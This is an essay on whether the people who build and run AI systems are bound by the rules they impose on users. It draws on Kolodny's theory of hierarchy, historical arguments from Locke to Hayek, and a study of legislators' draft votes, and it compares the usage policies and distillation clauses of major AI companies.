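# Subjecting those who control AI to the rules they impose on others

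## What does it mean for those in power to be bound by their own rules?

The people who build and run powerful artificial intelligence also write many of the rules on its use. A company that offers a chatbot publishes a list of prohibited uses and trains the chatbot to refuse certain requests. Legislators and regulators add laws, while police forces, armies and ministries use the same technology. The developers, executives and state operators who decide how to build, configure and use these systems are the *AI controllers*. Do the rules they make for others also bind them? If so, does that make their power easier to reconcile with the idea that people are equals?

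People demanded that rulers keep their own laws long before computers existed. The most directly relevant philosophy here comes from a book that is not about AI, *The Pecking Order: Social Hierarchy as a Philosophical Problem* (2023), by Niko Kolodny, a moral and political philosopher at Berkeley.

### Kolodny's account of hierarchy

Suppose a boss has equally good business reasons to dismiss an employee and to keep him. She would not wrong him by firing him. Instead she tells him that he can stay if he washes her car. The offer wrongs him, even though it gives him an option he would otherwise have lacked. Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, which contains the example, explains the wrong with the *claim against inferiority*, a person's moral claim not to be set below another person in a social hierarchy. The wrong does not fit either of two familiar philosophical explanations,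 namely that someone has invaded another's person or property, or that someone has failed to improve another's situation when fairness required it.

Such a hierarchy can have three ingredients. One person may have more power over another than the other has in return, including the power to withhold goods or shape the other's surroundings. One may have more authority, meaning that people generally comply with her commands. Or one may enjoy more regard from the rest of society, such as courtesy and a readiness to serve her interests. The relation has to be ongoing and between human beings. Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to call anyone the inferior of Procter and Gamble. On this view, people can't complain of becoming inferior to an AI company or a model, only to the individuals who act through the company. The same goes for governments, since Kolodny describes the state as "when the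 robes and badges are stripped away, other people" (quoted in Sharp (2023), *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*).

This account differs from the republican theory of domination, though readers who know that tradition in political thought may confuse the two. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains the difference from the republican side. For republicans, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom, however much latitude the master allows. Kolodny would replace non-domination with non-subordination, so that the wrong lies in the ranking of one person beneath another. According to *The Pecking Order*, Wilson's (2024) review of the book, one of Kolodny's reasons is that a complaint against other people's mere capacity to interfere may be impossible to satisfy, since others, at least when they act together, will always have that capacity.

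Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, his short summary of the book, describes his case that hierarchy is objectionable in itself as cumulative. On corruption, discrimination, democracy and several other topics, he tries to show that people's ordinary convictions make no sense otherwise. Sharp finds much of this compelling but points out that claims to improvement rest on interests everyone recognises, such as the interest in a flourishing life, while Kolodny names no comparable interest beneath claims against inferiority. A reader who thinks hierarchy is bad only for its effects can therefore accept the car-wash verdict and still want a different explanation.

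Everyone has superiors of some kind, and Kolodny does not object to all of them. Airline passengers, for example, follow the cabin crew's instructions during the flight, then leave the plane as the crew's fellow citizens. A *tempering factor* is a feature of an unequal relation that makes it less objectionable, or not objectionable, as a relation of inferiority. Objectionable hierarchy consists of disparities that are not sufficiently tempered, with slavery and caste as the extreme cases.

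Kolodny sorts the factors into primary and secondary. Primary factors, on Sharp's reading, mostly keep a disparity small. The inequality may be confined to isolated episodes, one setting, or a narrow range of commands; the person below may be able to leave easily; or the two may be equals in another relationship. Secondary factors apply to disparities that people cannot or should not keep small, above all those between officials and everyone else. Valliere (2025) counts eight secondary factors in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a doctoral thesis that criticises the book at length. Three of them are that impersonal reasons justify the office, that the official uses no more discretion than those reasons require, and that the people under the office have an equal opportunity to influence how its holder uses it.

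An AI company's customers can cancel a subscription, but they still need the secondary factors as well as the primary ones. Valliere reports that, for Kolodny, escape does not count if the person who leaves falls into an equivalent relation elsewhere. A customer who moves to another AI company with much the same terms has only changed superiors. A person whose employer or benefits office has installed the system has no subscription to cancel. Kolodny himself devotes a chapter of the book to the state and the firm together.

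### Equal application and Downward Equalization

*Equal application* is one of the secondary factors. Those who exercise power satisfy it when they are as subject to that power as the people under them. This follows the summary by Valliere, an anarchist who endorses the factor and wants a stricter version than Kolodny does. He gives two ways to satisfy it. The powerful may be as inclined to follow their own orders as everyone else is, or they may exercise their power in a way that affects them as much as it affects their subordinates.

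Rules can apply equally to those in power because they choose to comply or because they share the effects, and either can be true without the other. A mayor who bans lawn-watering in a drought and lets her own grass go brown, although no inspector would dare to fine her, is choosing to comply. The members of a water board that changes what goes into the town's supply share the effects if they drink from the same taps, whatever their character. Sharing the effects is more reliable than willingness to comply, which can lapse without anyone noticing, but it ends if the board members switch to bottled water.

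Valliere objects that equal application presupposes some way to monitor and correct the person who gives the orders. This seems too strong as part of the definition, because the mayor with the brown lawn meets it unsupervised. His objection is better taken as a point about evidence and durability. Townspeople who cannot see over the mayor's fence do not know whether the mayor is following the same rule they are, and they have no assurance that the mayor will follow it next summer. Kolodny ranks equal application as the least important of the secondary factors and thinks that some offices need exemptions from the rules they issue.

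Kolodny calls one primary factor *Downward Equalization*. As Sharp explains, an inequality between people at one level of decision is less objectionable if they stand as equals at a higher level. The higher level must be able to regulate the unequal decision, so that the decision is not final, and must itself be free of the inequality that prompted the complaint. This is different from being bound by one's own rules, although the name may suggest bringing the powerful down to the level of everyone else.

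Suppose a company executive closes a user's account, claiming that he broke the company's rules, and he loses access to years of stored work. She has power over him that he does not have over her, but a court can overrule her and order the company to reopen the account. If the court hears both of them under the same law, and they have an equal say in what that law should be, the inequality between them is subject to a relationship in which they are equals. Downward Equalization would then hold for the user's account even if the executive broke the company's rules every day without consequences. An executive who keeps every rule she makes satisfies equal application, but Downward Equalization is unmet if no court can review what she does to her users.

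Kolodny also uses the idea in his defence of representative democracy, and Wilson lays out the steps. If a person is subordinate to one body, and a second body controls the first, the person is really subordinate to the second. If he has equal influence over the second body, he is not subordinate to the people who make it up. And since they control the first body, he is not subordinate to its members either.

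Valliere rejects the last step. He imagines an emperor who regulates what masters may do to their slaves. The slave still has complaints against his master, and now also has complaints against the emperor and the courtiers who have the emperor's ear. Valliere argues that the problem remains even where the higher body is democratic, because the official stands before the citizen now, while the citizen's share in controlling that official takes effect at some other time and place. The official is still an immediate cause of what happens to the citizen, even if there is a more distant cause behind the official's actions.

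The emperor example is the weaker part of Valliere's objection. The emperor's rule fails the second condition, since the courtiers have influence over him and the slave has none, so Kolodny can agree that nothing has been tempered. The point about time is harder to answer. A user who wins in court after eighteen months has spent those months without his account, at the executive's discretion, and he may have needed a lawyer he could not afford. Kolodny concedes that representative democracy tempers officials' power less fully than direct democracy would, and tempering can be partial. Sharp adds that a million bondsmen who elect their next master have done little to reduce their servitude, though he thinks Kolodny can reply that equal influence was never supposed to be enough on its own. Part of Valliere's objection therefore survives, because a court above the company reduces the user's complaint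 without removing it, and by how much depends on how quickly and cheaply the user can get there.

### Three kinds of rule

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and train it further. To *deploy* a model is to put it to use. Engineers call a model an *agent* when they have connected it to tools that let it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Quite different kinds of rules govern what people may do with models and their weights.

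*Public law* consists of statutes, regulations and court decisions. It covers everyone in a territory, or everyone who engages in some activity, and the state enforces it with fines, damages or prison. Legislators and ministers who obey it are following their own rules. Company executives may lobby over it but do not enact it, so in obeying it they follow the same rules as their users.

*Usage policies and contracts* are private rules. A usage policy is a developer's published list of what users may and may not do with its models. Customers accept it along with the other terms when they open an account, and their agreement gives it legal force. The company can enforce it by suspending the account. A large customer, such as a government department, may negotiate a contract with limits of its own.

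*Refusals trained into the model* work without anyone's agreement. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the model then declines them when users make them. Some developers publish a *model-behaviour document*, which states how the model should act and whose instructions it should follow. They may also use *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers.

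In Kolodny's terms, a usage policy is an exercise of authority, because it tells people what to do and they can disobey. A trained refusal is closer to an exercise of power, because it shapes the user's surroundings as a locked door does, and a user who encounters one hasn't disobeyed anyone. Policies and refusals also satisfy equal application in different ways. An executive can satisfy it for a usage policy by being inclined to follow the policy. For a refusal, the developer's decision must affect her as it affects everyone else, which depends on which version of the model she uses.

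AI developers often have more than one version of a model. *Internal deployment* means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, and staff may use a new model this way before any customer can try it. A *helpful-only model* is a version trained to comply with requests, without the refusals built into the public one. Such versions have a legitimate use in testing, since a model that refuses dangerous questions gives testers a poor idea of how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. Both are forms of *privileged access*, meaning access to a model, or to a less restricted version of it, that the general public does not have. People with this access do not have to rely on the version offered to everyone else.

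### An executive who wants a profile

Suppose a company's usage policy forbids users to have the model profile private individuals by gathering scattered facts about their homes, habits and friends into a single file. The company has also trained its public model to refuse such requests. One of its executives is in a dispute with a neighbour over a planning application and wants to know more about him.

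She is subject to public law like anyone else. If her country has a data-protection or harassment statute that forbids what she has in mind, her job gives her no defence unless the statute contains an *exemption*, a provision that excludes her from a rule that would otherwise cover her, or some *immunity* protects her from suit or prosecution. A statute about what individuals do with personal data would cover her, but one that regulates only the AI products a company sells to the public might not, because she is not buying anything. Enforcement also requires someone to find out what she did, and the records of what she typed belong to her company.

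Whether the usage policy binds her depends on how she logs in. On an ordinary account at home, she has accepted the same terms as any other user. On an internal system at the office, she may never have accepted them. Her employment contract and the company's internal rules may contain the same prohibition. Even if they do, the company is the party entitled to enforce them, and she may be the person who decides when it enforces them and when it makes an exception. An ordinary user who wanted to run the same search could not first rewrite the policy to allow it.

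The trained refusal is the most impartial of the three as long as she uses the public model, which will refuse her exactly as it would refuse a stranger. If she can open a helpful-only version on the internal system, it won't refuse her. The law and the policy are unchanged, but she no longer faces the obstacle that stops most users most of the time.

If an executive has access to the helpful-only model but doesn't profile her neighbour with it because she accepts the rule against doing so, equal application holds by inclination, and her users are relying on her character. If the company gave its executives only the public version, equal application would hold by effect. If she does profile him, it holds in neither way, and her users can complain that she treats them as inferiors, because she has done with the system what she forbids them to do. The neighbour has a different complaint, since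 he may never have used the model and would object just as much if a stranger had profiled him. A court order to destroy the profile would give him much of what he wants, but it would do nothing for the users unless it also dealt with her access to the helpful-only model.

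## Why does it matter whether rule-makers obey their own rules?

Users might object to the executive's helpful-only model for either of two reasons. They might think she would design the refusals more carefully if she had to put up with them herself. This is the *incentive argument*, that people make milder laws when they have to live under them. Or they might accept the refusals but resent that she has exempted herself. This is the *standing argument*, that an exempt ruler stands above other people even if the rules are good.

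The incentive argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence of how rule-makers behave, such as their voting records, can support or weaken it. That evidence can't settle the standing argument, because it is a moral claim.

### From the Levellers to Hayek

The Levellers were a radical movement with strong support in Parliament's army during the English civil wars. *The Right to "Equal Privileges and Immunities"* (Schuman 1988) traces a family of American constitutional clauses back to demands they made in 1647. One of their pamphlets called for an end to all "privileges and protections above the law", which exempted some people from its force and ruined many others. Creditors, for instance, could not have a peer arrested for debt. The *Agreement of the People*, which followed, asked more mildly that in all laws "every person may be bound alike", and that no one be exempt from the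 ordinary courts because of birth, rank or property. Its next clause added that laws must be good as well as equal, so the Levellers apparently did not expect equality alone to make laws good.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that having to obey their own laws is "a new and near tie upon" legislators to make those laws for the public good (section 143). For the same reason, he thinks the people who make the laws should not also carry them out, since they would be tempted to exempt themselves. Once a collective body makes the laws, he writes in section 94, each member is subject to them on the same terms as the humblest person, and none can claim an exemption because of his superiority. Section 138 applies this to property. Locke fears that a permanent assembly or an absolute monarch will come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's and take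 what they like. He is less worried about an assembly that dissolves from time to time, because its members go home and live under the laws they have passed.

James Madison used the same idea to defend the proposed American constitution. In *Federalist* 57 (1788), he argues that the House of Representatives would be restrained by, among other things, frequent elections and the requirement that any law its members make apply in full to themselves and their friends. He did not assume that members would follow this requirement unprompted. He asks what would stop them from passing laws with exceptions in their own favour, and answers that the constitutional system, the nature of just laws and, above all, the vigilance of the people would do so.

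In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek made two separate claims for general rules. The first is that people who obey general rules laid down without regard to how they will apply to anyone in particular are not subject to another person's will. His reasons are that the lawgiver does not know the particular cases and that the judge has no choice about what follows from the rules and the facts (quoted in DBx 2024, *Quotation of the Day*). The second claim is the incentive argument. Hayek admits that a general rule could restrict liberty severely, but he thinks it unlikely, chiefly because the rule also covers those who lay it down and nobody can grant exceptions. Under those conditions he expects the law to forbid little that anyone could reasonably want to do.

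### Hobbes's objection

Thomas Hobbes thought it impossible to subject a sovereign to his own laws. In *Leviathan* (1651), he reasons that a sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and that a person who can be free whenever he likes is free already, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." Setting a judge over the sovereign would not help, he argues, because the judge would then be the real sovereign and would need a judge over him, and so on without end.

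One reply is that nobody has to hold all the power Hobbes describes. Locke's legislators can change the law only together, and after the assembly breaks up, each of them is subject to constables and courts he does not control. Judges apply statutes they did not write, and a legislature can remove a corrupt judge. If every office answers to some other office, oversight can run in a circle and does not require Hobbes's endless chain. Hobbes considered this and believed that divided powers destroy one another, an understandable view after a war between a king and his Parliament. But several states with divided powers have since lasted for generations.

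Hobbes also fails to distinguish repealing a law from escaping it. Suppose the mayor who banned lawn-watering wants a green lawn, and she can water hers only by lifting the ban for the whole town. Her neighbours can then water their lawns too, and they all know what she did. An exemption would release only her, perhaps without anyone finding out. A parliament that can repeal any law is therefore still subject to its laws in the way the incentive argument needs, provided that its members can't exempt themselves.

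Dividing power does not guarantee that those who share it will behave well. In an extract in *Friedrich Hayek*, Hayek recounts how Parliament fought the king mainly by demanding equal laws, then began to act as arbitrarily as he had. The English came to recognise that an act was arbitrary if it did not conform to existing principles of law, whoever had done it.

An AI company enforcing its own usage policy is much like Hobbes's sovereign, because it can waive the policy for one person without telling anyone. Its executives cannot waive public law in this way.

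### Hamowy's objection

In his 1961 review of Hayek's book, reprinted as Hamowy (1981), in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, Ronald Hamowy argues that a law can apply to everyone without distinction and still be thoroughly coercive. Hayek's test would not rule out a law that enslaved every male citizen for two years in the prime of life. Hamowy thinks conscription is such a law, and Hayek had accepted conscription. Hayek thought it avoided most of the evil of coercion because people can predict it and the state enforces it regardless of what they would otherwise be doing. Hamowy objects that a state could interfere with almost any basic freedom on those terms.

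This is a serious objection to Hayek's claim about freedom, since someone who foresees being drafted is still forced to serve. It is a weaker objection to the incentive argument. Conscription laws usually cover young men, and few of the legislators who vote for them are young, so a draft is general in form but puts little burden on the legislators.

Having to obey their own rules does less to restrain rulers who do not mind the burden. A legislature of teetotallers could ban alcohol and obey the ban strictly without losing anything. Hamowy does not put the objection this way, but Hayek had already raised a similar one in *The Constitution of Liberty*, where he imagines a fanatical religious group imposing restrictions that its own members are happy to observe. This did not greatly trouble him, because he thought religion was almost the only ground on which anyone had enforced severe restrictions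 on a whole population. He thought even the Scottish Sabbath was fairly harmless compared with what rulers do to selected groups.

Hayek replied to Hamowy later in 1961. In *Freedom and Coercion* (Hayek 1981), he concedes that general rules leave room to oppress dissenters, especially over religious observance and perhaps through bans like Prohibition. But he doubts that a legislature would ever ban drink if the rule had to apply without exceptions. American Prohibition gives him some support, since the statute that enforced it allowed sacramental wine, whisky on prescription, and whatever people had stored at home before the ban began. He concedes nothing on conscription. He says that only coercion can prevent coercion, so the aim is to keep the total as low as possible, and a country may need a draft to fend off a worse coercer from abroad. He attributes the long freedom of the Swiss to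 their acceptance of this.

Hayek also requires that coercion follow general rules, and that those rules be justified by the purpose of preventing worse coercion. He does not want to rely on that purpose alone, because somebody would then have to judge what was necessary in each case, and people would depend on that person's opinion.

The added condition would rule out the teetotallers' ban, which prevents no coercion. But it concerns the rule's purpose, not whether the rule-makers obey it, so Hayek in effect concedes that equal application is not enough. Hoy (1984) makes the related criticism that Hayek concentrates on the type of coercion and ignores the amount. Hamowy (1978), in *Law and the Liberal Society*, goes further and holds that a government under Hayek's rule of law guarantees freedom no better than one with broad discretion. That seems too strong, because applying rules without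 exceptions does block bad laws that the rule-makers would hate to live under. It does not block burdens that they would not notice or would enjoy, so the amount of protection depends on how alike the rulers and the ruled are.

### Sons, daughters and the draft

Conscription also provides the best test of whether rule-makers decide differently when their own rules affect them. During the 1917 debate on the American draft, Representative Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress liable to be drafted. Frank Clark of Florida, supporting him, thought it cowardly to send boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment 130 to 86, so no one can compare legislators who could be drafted with those who couldn't, but some legislators had sons who could be.

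McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, compared legislators who had sons of draft age with legislators who had daughters of the same age. Whether a child is a boy or a girl is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. The economists treat a vote, *V*, as a weighted average of four influences:

*V* = α₁*M* + α₂*P* + α₃*F* + θ*R*

A legislator's vote may depend on what voters want, what the party wants, the legislator's own fixed ideology, and the legislator's private interest. The question is whether private interest has a weight greater than zero. Having a son of draft age in principle changes only which vote would suit that interest.

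The study covers 248 House and Senate votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, including 140 in which the pro-draft side could be identified. The full sample has 2,287 legislators and 5,737 children. The main comparison uses 103 votes and 1,427 legislators with at least one child of draft age, and compares legislators who had the same number of sons and the same number of children. Those with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, when the average vote was 58 per cent in favour. Having a president from one's own party had an effect of about the same size, raising support for the draft by 11 points.

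McGuirk and colleagues found that legislators' support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points within a year of their youngest son becoming too old to be called up. This suggests that they had opposed the draft to protect their own sons. If having a son had made them think harder about other people's sons, they would presumably still have done so a year later. Among legislators with one son, another comparison found a jump of almost 19 points at the age limit. There was no such jump when an only daughter reached the same age. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons voted like other legislators.

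The comparison is imperfect because a daughter of draft age may have a husband of draft age. Among legislators with daughters and no sons, those whose daughters were of draft age voted for conscription less often than the others, 61 per cent of the time against 67, so the main estimate is probably too small. The economists also could not observe which sons went on to serve, and well-connected families had ways out. They cite an estimate that about a quarter of eligible men in privileged groups served during the Vietnam War, as draftees or as volunteers prompted by the draft. But a son who joined the National Guard to avoid combat still gave something up, and legislators' votes shifted even though a registered man's chance of dying in battle was only about 0.2 per cent across the four wars. Fairly small private risks therefore seem able to change how people legislate.

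McGuirk and colleagues also estimate that, if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 votes won by the pro-draft side would have gone the other way, including a 1970 Senate vote on ending the draft and a 1971 Senate vote on leaving southeast Asia. This estimate is rougher than the others because it assumes that the same bills would have come to the floor in such a Congress.

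The study supports the incentive argument's claim that laws become milder, but it doesn't establish that the milder laws were better. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, and by the Cold War that penalty had disappeared. McGuirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether these legislators or their colleagues served voters better. Fathers may have seen a cost that other legislators overlooked, or they may have refused a sacrifice that the country needed and left other people's sons to make it.

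### The Congressional Accountability Act

In the twentieth century, Congress passed several laws that it did not have to follow as an employer, contrary to Madison's claim that the House could make no law without living under it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set minimum wages and overtime pay, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required safe workplaces. As first passed, none of these laws gave an aide in a senator's office the rights that an employee of a private company had. Congress later extended some protections to its own staff, mostly through procedures that each chamber ran itself.

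The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 applied eleven employment laws to the legislative branch, including those on wages, discrimination, workplace safety and family leave. It let employees sue in federal court and set up an independent office to handle their complaints. It also required any committee reporting a bill on employment to explain how the bill would apply to Congress or, if it would not, why not.

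Some laws still don't apply to Congress. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public demand records from executive agencies but not from a senator's office. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report wrongdoing, doesn't cover congressional staff.

The history fits the incentive argument only loosely. Congress readily wrote costly employment laws while it was exempt from them, but all eleven are still in force, so having to follow them as an employer did not lead Congress to repeal them. One explanation is that members never felt much of the cost. A shopkeeper pays overtime out of his own takings, while a senator's office pays it with public money. For more than twenty years, a Treasury account covered even settlements of harassment claims. In 2018 Congress began requiring members to repay the Treasury for harassment they commit themselves. A legal duty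 gives rule-makers an incentive only if they personally pay for complying with it or breaking it.

### When AI controllers feel the cost of their own rules

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse all questions about doses of medicine. The executive who approved the refusal uses the same public model as everyone else, so the rule applies equally to her. But she can call a doctor when she needs one, and she has never asked a chatbot about medicine. The refusal hurts people who can't get a doctor's appointment or can't pay for one. Like the teetotal legislator, the executive loses nothing under her own rule. She may even gain from it, since a chatbot that avoids the subject won't get the company sued over a wrong dose. A developer that never needs the service it restricts has little reason to notice when the restriction goes too far.

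A helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, removes the incentive to write fair rules even from an executive who needs the service. Locke relied on legislators becoming subject to their own laws again when the assembly dissolved, but an executive with such a model on her office computer never has to return to the public version. It also matters how easily the rules can be changed. Hayek had in mind laws that lawmakers could not adjust to suit particular people, whereas a company can change what its model refuses a week after seeing exactly who was refused.

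The incentive is stronger if the company's staff depend on the public product. Engineers who write code with the public model will quickly notice when it refuses harmless requests, and they are well placed to do something about it. Families may also matter, if executives are like legislators. An executive whose fifteen-year-old son talks to the public chatbot every night has a reason to care how it answers teenagers. Judging by legislators' voting records, she may care less after he turns eighteen.

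Officials have more reason to care about an AI system's mistakes when it will be used on them too. A minister who introduces automated fraud checks on housing benefit will probably never claim it. If she introduces the same checks on tax returns, they will cover her own, and she will want to know how often they flag honest people for fraud.

This incentive to make rules milder may do harm when a rule protects outsiders. The refusal to profile private individuals protects people like the executive's neighbour, who may never use the model. If the executive has to live with that refusal and finds it a nuisance, she has a reason to weaken it, which would leave her neighbour less protected. Being subject to one's own rules works best as a safeguard when the people a rule burdens are also the people it is meant to help.

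### The standing argument

Now suppose that the company's refusals are exactly right, as independent experts have confirmed. The executive still keeps her helpful-only model, but she uses it only for harmless things like settling bets. Nobody is worse off, so her users have no complaint under the incentive argument. Many of them would probably object anyway, because she requires them to accept a limit that she will not accept herself, and the only reason is that she is in charge.

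A shopkeeper in 1990 could have felt the same way about Congress. Even if he thought the overtime law was just and willingly paid what he owed, he could still have resented that the people who wrote it had exempted themselves. Paul Gowder, a theorist of the rule of law, describes this kind of wrong in *The Rule of Law and Equality*, where he calls it hubris when officials use their powers to claim a superior status.

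The standing argument relies on Kolodny's view that hierarchy is objectionable in itself. Someone who objects to hierarchy only because of its effects can accept part of the argument, since users who learn of the executive's privilege may feel belittled. But that person has no objection left if the executive keeps her privilege secret and it changes nobody's life, whereas someone who shares Kolodny's view may think the users' ignorance makes it worse. Sharp tentatively suggests that the wrong may be a failure to show the respect people owe one another as agents. That fits the executive's case fairly well, because she demands from others a restraint she thinks is beneath her.

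The standing argument resembles something much less attractive, which Alexis de Tocqueville warned of in his writing on American democracy in the 1830s. Schuman quotes his remark that there is "a depraved taste for equality", which makes the weak want to drag the powerful down to their own level. If the company took away the executive's helpful-only model, no user would get anything new, so the standing argument could be just envy.

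When a rule-maker exempts herself from a rule she applies to users, they can object to that unequal relationship without envying what she has. Ending the exemption would change the relationship even if it gave the users no new abilities. Still, this argument about standing should not count for too much on its own. If a safety tester needs the helpful-only model to find dangerous faults, ending her access for the sake of equality would harm the people it was supposed to respect.

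Having to obey a rule does not always give its maker a reason to improve it. An executive who bans medical questions to her company's AI, and never asks any herself, obeys her own rule. She has not set herself above her users in that respect, but the rule may be bad and she has no reason to fix it. People who want good rules from those who control AI therefore need something besides equal application, such as a say in what the rules are.

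It also matters who can insist on equal treatment. Schuman contrasts two kinds of American constitutional clause. Guarantees of "equal protection", he says, typically come from the privileged, who promise to treat the disadvantaged equally. Clauses on "equal privileges", which go back to the Levellers' demands and the Virginia Declaration of Rights of 1776, typically come from people without privileges and are a warning to those who have or want them. An AI company that announces that its executives will follow its usage policy is making a promise of the first kind. Its users may welcome the promise, but the executives can take it back, so the users' equal standing depends on the executives' goodwill until someone else can hold them to it.

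## Do AI companies follow the usage rules they set for users?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all publish rules on what people may do with their models. None of the four usage policies includes a promise that the company's own executives will follow it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). It now contracts with its customers under the name SpaceXSI.

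### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban sexual material involving children, intimate images of real people made without their consent, fraud, hacking, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Their other rules vary. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. Anthropic bans erotic chat and "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. SpaceXSI's list is shorter and begins with a request that users "be a good human".

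The real policies also differ on whether the executive could compile a file on her neighbour. OpenAI bars users from profiling people with their private information unless those people authorise it. Anthropic bars tracking someone's movements or online activities without consent, and compiling a dossier to harass, surveil or harm them, so whether she broke its rules would depend largely on how she gathered the facts and why. Google bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. SpaceXSI bars stalking and doxing, which means publishing someone's private details.

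Users who break the rules can lose access. Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit the service, or suspend or close the account. Google says on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses both automated detection and human review. It may restrict a repeat violator's whole Google account, which for many people includes email. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers let the company delete an account without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user broke the rules. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprises are somewhat more lenient. The company can block particular requests without warning, but it normally gives a customer at least two business days to fix a breach before suspending the service.

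All four companies let users appeal, but only to the company that made the decision. Taking a dispute outside the company is harder. SpaceXSI sends most consumer disputes to courts in two Texas counties and asks users to give up class actions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide for arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap the company's total liability, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 or six months of the user's payments. A court or an arbitrator could still serve as the higher level that Downward Equalization needs, but few people will hire a lawyer to recover $100.

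Companies used to disclose even less about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports on ten leading developers whose policies researchers had catalogued in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

### Do the policies bind the company?

Read literally, some of the rules already cover the companies' own staff. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products or services. An Anthropic recruiter who uses Claude, the company's model, to rank job applicants must therefore tell the applicants about the AI and have a qualified person review the ranking, as any other employer must. SpaceXSI's policy covers "anyone using our Service", and OpenAI's covers "your use" of its services, which would include an employee's use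 of ChatGPT at home.

This coverage extends only to the company's "products or services", and a model that staff run on the company's own computers before release is not clearly one of these. Google's restrictions apply only in products and services that refer to the policy, so Google could keep an internal tool outside the policy by leaving out the reference.

None of the four usage policies explicitly binds the company, its employees or its executives, or sets a penalty for them. The companies presumably have internal rules for staff and may monitor how staff use their models, but the usage policies don't include those rules.

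Some of the prohibitions could not bind the company even in principle, because they only forbid acting without its permission, and an executive who can grant that permission can authorise herself. Anthropic bars users from bypassing its safeguards "without prior authorization from Anthropic". SpaceXSI exempts its official red team, the people it asks to attack its models to find faults, and anyone with its written consent.

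There are good reasons for some exceptions to the usage rules. Somebody has to try to break the safeguards, and security researchers need help that would be dangerous to give to other people. Anthropic runs programmes in which these researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants particular partners case-by-case exceptions after reviewing the proposed use and the precautions, Google allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and governments can negotiate their own terms. But the policies include no check on exceptions that a company makes for itself. For example, Anthropic's policy doesn't require an executive who wants looser safeguards to explain why to anyone outside the company, although a security researcher has to explain this to Anthropic.

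The companies do have some obligations to their customers. SpaceXSI agrees not to train its models on business customers' content, subject to those customers' settings, and Anthropic promises subscribers 30 days' notice of a price rise. But these are obligations as a seller, and an executive could honour all of them while using an internal model to do what the usage policy forbids.

### Training on other people's work

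One rule concerns *distillation*, which the companies do every day. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch.

All four companies restrict the use of their services to develop competing models. OpenAI forbids users to use its models or their outputs to help train a model intended as an alternative or substitute for its own. The November 2026 version of this rule covers training data, practice tasks, scores and corrections, and applies even to someone who prepares the material but never trains the model. In *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, OpenAI calls this a clarification of existing restrictions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from using the service to build models that compete with it. SpaceXSI extends its ban to "any products or services"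 that compete with it, directly or indirectly.

The ban in Anthropic's usage policy is broader in another way, because it covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude. Suppose a bakery asks Claude to label a thousand customer reviews, then trains a small program on the labels to pick out complaints. The bakery would need Anthropic's permission, but OpenAI's rule would probably allow the same project because the program is no substitute for ChatGPT.

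The customer may even own the outputs. SpaceXSI's enterprise terms give the customer all rights in them "in perpetuity", but forbid the customer to train an AI system on them unless the order form allows it. The bakery could sell a poster of its labels, but would need that permission to train a model on them.

The companies have more freedom with what their users write. Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even if they do, it may train on conversations that it flags for safety review or that users have rated. SpaceXSI takes an irrevocable, perpetual licence to what consumers submit, although users who log in can keep their content out of training. A novelist who discusses her draft with a chatbot may therefore help train its successor, but the contract forbids her to train a model on the chatbot's suggestions.

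Most of the training material came from people who never signed a contract. Developers trained their models on books, journalism and websites, usually without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its users' posts in breach of its terms of use, which Anthropic disputed. The Reddit suit is the closest parallel to the distillation clauses, because Reddit was also relying on published terms to stop someone from training on its material.

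In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the output. That month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Many people were unsympathetic. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale, although his own company forbids its customers to distil Grok.

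Developers argue that, legally, learning from a book to make something new differs from copying a product to compete with it. Judge William Alsup partly supported this in the authors' case in June 2025. He held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Writers reply that a model that produces thousands of novels does compete with novelists. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, took that argument seriously in a case against Meta the same month, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales.

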